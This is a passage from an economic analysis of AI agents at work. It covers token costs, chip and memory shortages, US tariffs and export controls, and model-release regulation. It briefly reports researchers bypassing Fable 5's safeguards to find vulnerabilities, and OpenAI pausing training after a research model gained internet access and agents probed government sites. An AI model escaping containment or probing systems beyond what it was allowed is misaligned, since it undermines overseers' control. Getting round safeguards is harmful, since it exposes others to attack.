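The insurer can buy Claude Fable 5.2, so it isn't far behind Anthropic in access to models. A small lead can still matter, as METR's pilot suggests, and AI companies use models that nobody else has. But a lead of a few months seems unlikely to explain most of the difference between a research programme that moves twice as fast and a firm whose executives see no effect.

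At OpenAI, agent use has grown faster among researchers than among other teams. Those teams presumably have access to many of the same models and, like the researchers, don't have to wait for a vendor's permission. This suggests that the kind of work is a major reason for the gap, though the researchers may also be keener or have larger budgets. The comparison covers only use, so it doesn't show how much each team gained.

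At an ordinary firm, slow approvals, scattered records and review queues add to these differences. It is hard to estimate their share of the gap by comparing AI companies with everyone else, because the two groups differ in nearly every other way. Comparing software teams at an AI company and a bank, both using the same model, would be more informative. If the bank's teams gained almost as much, differences in the kind of work would explain most of the gap. If they gained much less, the bank's own systems and rules would be the more likely cause.

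Timing may explain part of the gap. Even OpenAI's typical researcher didn't use agents heavily until the summer of 2026, while the executives were mostly describing the years before that. The measures also differ. METR judged Anthropic by its models' scores on well-specified tasks, which respond quickly to better research, whereas the executives judged their firms by overall productivity. A firm that adopted agents in July could already have sped up its software work considerably without any effect showing in its annual accounts.

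Cost may also explain some of it. At list prices, $600 of agent use a day comes to about $138,000 per user over 230 working days. OpenAI can justify that for a researcher whose idea might improve a model that many people use, and it presumably pays less than list price to run its own models. The insurer couldn't justify it for a billing clerk, even if the clerk were eager to use agents, unless the same work became much cheaper.

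## The supply and cost of computing power

At $600 a day, agents would cost the insurer more than the billing clerk who used them. Whether that changes depends on how many AI chips the industry can build and how much work each chip can do.

Developers use training compute to make the next models more capable, while inference compute limits how many tasks people can give those models. A shortage of training compute would make new models weaker or delay them, while too little inference compute would raise prices and cause usage limits and long waits, even for existing models. Most AI chips can do either job, so a developer that sells more agent time has fewer chips for research until it gets more chips.

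### What one long task costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. They have separate prices for text the model reads for the first time, text it rereads, and text it writes, including its reasoning. The price of rereading matters for agents because the software sends the model the whole record of the job again at every step. The companies keep a processed copy of that record, called a cache, and charge much less for reading it than for reading new text.

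The earlier delegation example assumed that an agent's run cost $40, on a feature that would cost $800 in an engineer's time. Suppose the run takes 300 steps, and at each step the model writes 1,000 tokens and gets back 1,000 more, such as a file or a test result. The record of the run grows to 600,000 tokens. Because the model rereads the record at each step, it rereads a total of 2,000 × (300 × 299 / 2) tokens, or about 90 million. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and OpenAI's price list.

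| | Tokens | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read for the first time | 0.6 million | $4.80 | $4.80 | $1.20 |
| Reread from the cache | 89.7 million | $17.94 | $35.88 | $17.94 |
| Written | 0.3 million | $12.00 | $12.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | | $35 | $53 | $22 |

The table can't show which model is cheapest, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. In September, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 got the same score on its general index, but Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000.

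Fable 5.2's run costs about 4% as much as the engineer, and half of that goes to rereading cached text. If that text were billed at the full input price, the run would cost $734, nearly as much as the engineer. The price of cached text therefore matters a lot for agents. When Anthropic cut that price by 75% with Fable 5.1 and kept its other prices the same, the cost of heavily agentic work fell by up to 45%, according to the Free Press Journal.

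Cost also rises faster than the length of a job. If an agent kept its whole record, a run of 600 steps would cost about three times as much as one of 300. The longer run's record would also exceed the million tokens that, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can take in. Agents therefore summarise older parts of a long job, which saves money but can lose a detail they need later.

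Failed attempts raise the cost of delegating work to AI. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. If the insurer's feature had the same 41.3% chance of acceptance, one attempt would cost $35 to run and $150 to review, and redoing rejected work would add an average of $470 in engineers' time. The total of $655 is less than the $800 cost of having an engineer do the work from the start, whereas at Fable 5's 15.8% acceptance rate, delegation was more expensive than using the engineer.

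The insurer could also run four attempts in parallel and use automatic tests to pick the best. If the attempts succeed independently, at least one is good 88% of the time, and the expected total cost falls to $384. That figure is optimistic, because agents tend to fail some tasks on every attempt. If a person had to review all four attempts instead, the total would be $834, more than the engineer costs. Extra computing power is therefore a much better substitute for skill when work can be checked automatically than when a person has to review it.

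Office work leaves a smaller margin. In *Agent经济学拐点*, 赵 cites an estimate by Fabrizio Serafini of the venture capital firm a16z that an agent operating a computer costs $6 to $8 an hour. Offshore staff in India cost about $10, and American back-office staff $30 to $45. Serafini's full range for agents goes up to $15, and an AI investor has reason to favour low figures. An American insurer would still save a lot per hour of clerical work, but a firm that already uses offshore staff might save almost nothing after paying to have the agent's work checked.

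### Cheaper ability and larger bills

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Reaching one score on a science exam cost $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

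The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the overall pace at five- to tenfold a year, while CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the latest year's fall at about thirtyfold. Recent releases suggest that the pace hasn't slowed. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after Astra came out.

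These figures describe work that AI could already do, but the newest models often cost more to use than the ones they replace. GPT-6 Astra's price per token was two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's, and each task on the index cost about 60% more even though Astra used fewer tokens. Competition limits such increases. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war, and both Anthropic and OpenAI cut the token prices of their top models by 20% in November.

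Total spending has risen because people give agents more tasks, and longer ones. Emberson measured that growth at list prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If the price of a given level of ability falls 13-fold in a year and a firm uses 40 times as much of it, the firm's bill still triples.

For the insurer's feature, a further 13-fold fall in price would cut the cost of the run from $35 to under $3. That would save only 5% of the $655 total, because the rest is review and rework. Cheaper computing power would help the insurer more if the insurer used it for extra attempts, or for jobs so long that the run is a large part of the cost.

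### Firms that capped their spending

Several large firms limited their staff's use of AI in 2026. Uber spent its whole year's budget for AI coding by April, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool (张, *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*). The same article cites reports that Walmart had capped use of its coding tools (Bloomberg), AT&T had restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot (The Information), and Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard ranking staff by AI use (Financial Times). Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, cites Ramp data showing that the firms that used AI most heavily spent about $7,500 per employee each month.

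More limits followed in the autumn. Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 in October (Blake, 2026, *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*). According to a leaked memo reported by 404 Media, Accenture provided $29 a month per person for Claude and charged anything above that to project budgets. Some employees had been spending up to $1,000. Accenture told Forbes that it had not set a firm limit. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, considers a small basic allowance plus project funding sensible.

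A spending cap set in dollars allows more work as prices fall. When Uber set its $1,500 monthly limit in June, the 300-step run would have cost about $111 at Fable 5's list prices, so the limit covered 13 runs a month. At Fable 5.2's prices it covers 43, or about two every working day. The increase would be smaller for jobs that involve less rereading.

The caps show that some firms doubted the extra use was worth its price. An Uber executive said the company wasn't seeing clear productivity gains to match the cost. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing because a firm can recover next quarter from overspending but can't recover from falling behind. That argument is persuasive for an engineer who completes an $800 feature with a $35 run, but much less so for employees who used tokens to climb a leaderboard.

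### Chips and memory

A leading AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

The main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025 was in chip packaging, and it eased because manufacturers expanded quickly. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later.

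Memory then became the main shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three large memory suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage was likely to last through 2027. Customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. A new memory factory usually takes two years or more to build and equip, so one begun in 2026 would mostly add supply from 2028 onward.

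HBM has also become the largest cost in an AI chip. The four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, according to Epoch AI.

Logic has been easier to get because AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and PCs for it. That can't continue for long. If AI's use of advanced logic doubled every year and total output stayed the same, its share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. Output will grow, so the shortage should come somewhat later, but new factories take years to build and need scarce machines. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, predicts that those machines will become the main limit between 2028 and 2030. ASML, their only maker, builds about 70 a year and may reach 100 a year by 2030. Import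 duties and export controls could change who gets the chips.

### Electricity, buildings and finance

Finished chips need a building with power and cooling. Patel considered electricity and data centres the main limit in 2024 and 2025, before logic and memory overtook them. Power is still short in many places. A large data centre can take a year or two to build, while the substations and transmission lines that supply it often take longer. Some developers avoid part of the wait by generating electricity on site. The shortage will end at different times in different places, depending on the local grid.

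These delays affect the computing power that ordinary firms can rent. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* warns of longer waits for reserved capacity and less predictable prices. A company that builds its own cluster may also have to wait for networking and cooling equipment.

Finance is different because it can tighten or loosen within weeks. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) reports that AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, betting that agents will do work people do today. Continued funding depends largely on demand for those agents. Li and Bye used memory shipments to estimate how many chips the industry could make from 2025 to 2027. If those chips ran today's best models day and night, they could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees,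 compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

If only a fifth of the chips served paying customers, they would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, but leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. A glut of agents could therefore follow the memory shortage. The glut would make the next round of data centres harder to finance, but agents might become very cheap in the meantime because the installed chips would keep running.

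### Chinese open-weight models

Firms can also save money by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines. The best ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese. Li and Bye estimate that the same supply of chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than ten times as many as with the most capable models.

Open-weight models save money but are less capable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its general index in October to rely mainly on private tests, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12, possibly because open-weight developers had tuned their models more closely to public tests. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models lag the best models by six to seven months. A lag like that hardly matters for writing letters or doing simple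 document searches.

To cut costs, many firms send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% this way, and that it wants to raise the share of work that open models handle from 40% to 60–70%.

Open models do less to cut the cost of difficult work. On GDPx, Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models performed best at almost every level of cost, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash narrowly ahead only at the lowest. A firm may still prefer an open model to keep confidential data on its own machines.

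### Whether shortages will slow progress before 2030

The case for a slowdown mostly concerns training. Memory chips will be in short supply until about the end of 2027, logic chips may run short next, and investors could lose patience at any point. Developers also can't keep increasing their spending on chips several-fold a year for long. The philosopher Toby Ord raises a concern about inference costs. He argues that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which someone has to pay for every time a model does the task.

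Epoch AI accepts part of Ord's argument but replies that the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. Past prices support this reply. At the average rate of decline, a task that costs $1,000 to run when it first becomes possible would cost about $77 a year later. Developers may have caused some of the past fall by selling below cost to win customers, as Landymore suggests, but a 725-fold fall in 18 months is too large for discounts to explain most of it.

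Efficiency gains are less certain to make up for a shortage of computing power for training. Cotra assumes that compute and better methods each supply half of the growth in capability. If Cotra is right, and training compute grew half as fast while methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by roughly a quarter. METR's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.8, and the 50% horizon would reach 200 hours in about 11 months instead of eight. If training compute stopped growing, the doubling time would be 7.2 months, close to the trend METR reported in March 2025. The true slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

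A shortage of chips therefore seems more likely to delay the models of 2028 and 2029 than to keep firms from using the ones they already have. A sharp fall in investment would probably have a similar effect, since developers would cancel future data centres long before they switched off working ones.

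## Tariffs and export controls

Many of the chips and servers in American data centres come from abroad, so trade policy affects how much computing power firms can get and what they pay for it. A tariff raises the price of this hardware, while an export control limits who may buy it and how much, whatever price they offer. By December 2026, US tariffs had added little to the cost of large American data centres, while export controls had probably held back China's computing capacity a great deal.

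### Duties in December 2026

The main US duty on AI chips took effect on 15 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, sets a rate of 25% but applies it to very few products. A chip is covered only if it falls within one of two narrow ranges of processing power and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are covered, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026). The duty doesn't apply to faster chips or to memory chips sold separately.

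Even an H200 is exempt from the tariff if the buyer wants it for a US data centre, research, a startup or several other American uses. The tariff's text defines a data centre as a site with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load, so a firm building a small cluster would need to qualify under another exemption, choose a different chip or pay the duty. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country in the first half of 2026 and paid almost none of the duty.

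The duty probably falls mostly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government, and he called the payment a tariff (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). The January text also bars importers from reclaiming the duty when they re-export the chips.

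In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law doesn't authorise tariffs. This ended Trump's broad "reciprocal" duties of 2025 but left the Section 232 duties in place, because they rest on a different law. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) says that the administration wants to replace the lost revenue. On 25 November the administration proposed duties on 14 economies under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices.

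Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists proposed maximum rates of 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, 18% for Malaysia and Thailand, 20% for China and 35% for Vietnam. The tariffs are not yet in effect, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by 5 January 2027. *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) reports that the proposal excludes chips, IT equipment, steel, aluminium and copper.

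| Goods | Duty in force | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips, and servers that contain them | 25%, with exemptions for most US uses | A second phase could end the data centre exemption |
| Other AI chips, other servers, and memory | None under the January text | A second phase could include them |
| Steel, aluminium and copper | Separate Section 232 duties, which reached 50% in 2025 | None under the November proposal |
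| Transformers and other electrical equipment | Depends on metal content and country of origin | The November proposal could add to it |

### From the duty to the user's bill

A duty raises the cost of building a data centre by

imported share × rate × part passed on

If imports make up 60% of the cost, the tariff rate is 25% and sellers pass on the whole duty, the cost rises by 15%. If the price of a given AI ability halves every six months, users then wait 6 × log₂(1.15), or about 1.2 months, longer for it to fall to any given level.

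An industry estimate is close to that 15%. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, calculates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25% duty on chips and servers would equal a 15.6% tax on data centre construction. This implies that the taxed goods make up about 62% of the cost. But prices have fallen faster than in the example. Roodman and Bye measured an average fall of 47% a quarter, which halves the price every 3.3 months. They found a slower fall two years after a model first reaches a given score, with the price halving every 5.4 months.

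| Case | Rise in cost | Price halves every | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 15% | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| CCIA's estimate, average fall in price | 15.6% | 3.3 months | 0.7 months |
| The same, with half the duty passed on | 7.8% | 3.3 months | 0.4 months |
| CCIA's estimate, slower fall in price | 15.6% | 5.4 months | 1.1 months |

These delays are probably overestimates, because construction is only part of the cost of running a model and the duty wouldn't apply to existing data centres. Most users would hardly notice the effect. Even if the price of computing power rose by the full 15.6%, the agent's run on the insurer's $800 feature would cost about $40 instead of $35. The expected total cost, including review and rework, would rise from $655 to $660.

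Duties on metals matter even less. If imported steel, aluminium and copper make up 3% of a data centre's cost, a 50% duty on them adds 1.5% to the total.

A developer that trains models would feel the duty more. If costs rose 15.6%, it could buy 13.5% less computing power with the same budget. If its training compute normally grows fourfold a year, it would reach any given level about 1.3 months late. The delay would not lengthen as long as the budget kept growing at the old rate.

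### The cost of not knowing

Firms may not keep increasing their budgets, and CCIA estimates that the duty would put about $900 billion of planned US data centre investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. That figure depends heavily on how many projects firms would cancel, which is hard to predict, and CCIA represents an industry that doesn't want to pay the duty. CCIA's estimate of the annual cost doubled from $90 billion in June to $180 billion in October, partly because it now assumes more planned investment.

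A duty that might be imposed can do more harm than one already in force. If a developer postpones a data centre for six months to see whether the exemption will survive, its customers lose six months of that capacity even if the government keeps the exemption. That delay is several times the one in the table.

Developers have had little information to plan with. The January text required the Commerce Department to report on the data centre chip market by 1 July, so that the president could reconsider the duty. Stan (2026) notes in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the department still hadn't published its review in late August, and CCIA described the exemption as still under review in October. Duties on other goods have been just as hard to predict. According to CFIB's *Canada-U.S. Trade*, the government postponed 50% US duties on various Canadian products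 on 18 August, the day before they were due to start.

Uncertainty hasn't stopped the construction boom. According to an International Energy Agency report cited by ABC News, five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would probably spend 75% more in 2026. The threat of a duty can also bring orders forward, as buyers try to import servers before it starts. The harm is therefore more likely to fall on projects that were only just worth building and smaller sites that can't count on the exemption.

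### Which chips China may buy

The United States has required licences for exports of certain advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

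Keeping those chips at home wouldn't do much for American buyers. The $2.4 billion is only about 3% of the value of the processing units the United States imported in an average quarter in early 2026.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has restricted this since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

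"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The January tariff's range for chips like the H200 is 14,000 to 17,500 units each, so the limit allows roughly 690 to 860 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

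The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' operations there are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Singaporean bank that wants its own cluster could therefore wait months for a licence, while an American rival in Singapore gets its chips without one. The tariff calculation doesn't include this kind of delay, which the bank can't shorten by paying 25% more.

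The controls also give the government a say in which foreign customers get chips. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar to allow exports worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the government's new term for AI.

### Smuggling and enforcement

A control on physical goods works only if the goods stay where the licence says. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, though he says Nvidia didn't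 know.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The $12 billion is the value of the deals, not of the chips that were smuggled. But that is five times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in its third quarter, so smuggling would be significant even if it accounted for only a modest share of the total.

Renting chips is harder to police than shipping them, because nothing crosses a border. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To make such use easier to police, the November rule requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face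 import restrictions or lose access to chips. A data centre can check a customer's registered owner fairly easily, but a chain of intermediaries can hide the company actually using the chips.

### China's computing capacity

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

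The largest site has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, a gap of 3.8 doublings. If the largest site's capacity doubled every year, Horinger would be almost four years behind. This comparison covers only these two sites, not each country's total capacity, and it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones than that gap suggests. Mantell and Stewart estimate that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Rented chips, smuggled chips and more efficient training could explain part of the difference. A shortage of chips should also limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve, even when its model is nearly as good.

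Huawei's chips are already good enough for some of that work. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Flash is one of DeepSeek's cheaper models, and running a model is easier than training it because answering a customer's request takes far fewer chips working together. The announcement is good evidence that China can run agents on its own chips, but weak evidence that it can train the next leading model on them.

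### Whether barriers build supply

The American case for tariffs starts with the country's dependence on imported chips. According to the January text, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of what it needs. A broad duty would give buyers a reason to prefer American chips. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick plans to exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. This exemption would also give foreign chipmakers a reason to build there. Some American manufacturers want protection too. EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026) reports industry support for November's proposal.

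The existing chip duty can't have done much to bring this about, since it exempts most American buyers. A broader duty would raise prices long before it raised supply, because a memory factory begun in 2027 would mostly add supply from 2029. Exempting firms that promise to build factories would reduce the cost to buyers, but those firms would avoid the duty years before their factories produced anything.

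In October, before the government proposed its Section 301 duties, CCIA also argued that tariffs against foreign overproduction don't suit computing equipment, because it is scarce. It points out that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025 while their average value rose three and a half times. This looks more like scarcity than a flood of cheap goods, but a 2025 server does far more work than a 2019 one, so some of the higher price reflects better machines.

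Export controls could also expand China's domestic chip supply. Huang argues that they help Huawei by protecting its market, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Experts quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) agree with Huang that American pressure could speed up the switch to Chinese chips.

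DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips partly supports Huang's argument, but Horinger's size suggests that protection hasn't yet made up for the chips China can't buy. For the next few years, the controls seem likely to leave Chinese firms with less computing power than they would otherwise have. The longer-term effect depends on how quickly Huawei can increase production. If it succeeds, Chinese firms will have less reason to buy from Nvidia even if the United States lifts the controls.

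## Regulation, professional licences and liability

Rules affect AI at work in four ways. They can delay a model's release, restrict what firms use it for, require a qualified person to approve the work, or determine who pays for harm. An insurer, for example, could face all four.

| What the rule does | Example at the insurer | What it can hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Delays a model | A government review holds back the model it planned to use | All work that needs that model |
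| Restricts a use | Some states must approve new premiums before it can charge them | One kind of decision, however good the model |
| Requires approval | A qualified actuary signs a yearly opinion on the money set aside for claims | Work that needs the signature |
| Assigns the cost of harm | It must repay customers whom its agent overcharged | Work where a mistake could be expensive |

### Delayed and withdrawn models

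The US government applied export controls to AI models in June 2026, after years of using them on chips. Earlier that month, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, prompted by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Under the order, agencies measure models' hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer. The scheme is voluntary, and that part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

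Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic cut off all users to ensure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the directive gave no details that outsiders could use to check it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the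 next day.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners, and officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI agreed two weeks after the action against Anthropic, so its consent was probably not entirely free, though it might have agreed anyway.

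At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a delay of *d* days in releasing a model to users shortens the longest task they can hand over by a fraction of 1 − 2^(−d/110).

| Delay | Days | Share of a doubling | Reduction in users' time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's limited preview | 12 | 11% | 7% |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | 19 | 17% | 11% |
| A full 30-day review | 30 | 27% | 17% |

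The 19-day withdrawal therefore lasted about a sixth of one doubling time. If every new model were held back for 30 days, users would stay 30 days behind, but the gap wouldn't grow as long as developers kept training. These delays are short compared with the twelve months one corporation took to approve a finished agent application.

Withdrawing a model does more damage than delaying its launch for the same length of time, because customers may already depend on it. If the insurer had been using Fable 5 to switch over its tax module, it would have had to move to an older model and repeat its tests. It could reduce this risk by keeping a second developer's model ready. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that customers may need ways to check the nationality of their own users.

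Some of the disruption also outlasted the withdrawal. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the new arrangement a de facto licensing system. The government still hadn't published its framework in mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the legal group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. The legal basis is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers export law a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category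 for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Officials might therefore rely on a different law next time, which makes the next restriction harder to plan for.

### OpenAI's pauses

Developers sometimes stop work without being ordered to. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. In August, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company tightened its safeguards because a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing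 AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

The September pause lasted 11 days, a tenth of a doubling period. A pause in training can slow progress more than a release delay of the same length, because it postpones the next model and any research that model would have helped with. According to the August statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold while smaller training continued. Depending on how long that hold lasted, it could have delayed later models by more than both pauses together.

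### Hiring, credit, medicine and personal data

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. A company that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The deadline for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The deadline for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026)). The amendment didn't suspend the duties for general-purpose models or the bans on certain practices, which already apply. Most transparency duties started on 2 August 2026 as planned (Steptoe's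 *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

If METR's November pace continued, the length of tasks agents can complete would double 4.4 times during the 16-month postponement for hiring and credit systems. Agents could then complete tasks about 20 times as long by the time the duties applied. Rules written mainly for software that scores job applications may then have to cover agents that run the whole recruitment process.

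Older laws already restrict many of these decisions. American lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons, so they can't rely on a model whose rejections they can't explain. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so having an employee approve the result doesn't always exempt a firm from the rule. Software that diagnoses patients generally counts as a medical device and needs clearance before sale.

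The July amendment also removed an obstacle to testing AI for bias. To check whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently, for example, a firm may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally protects strictly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows more developers and users of AI to process such data for this purpose, under safeguards and only when strictly necessary.

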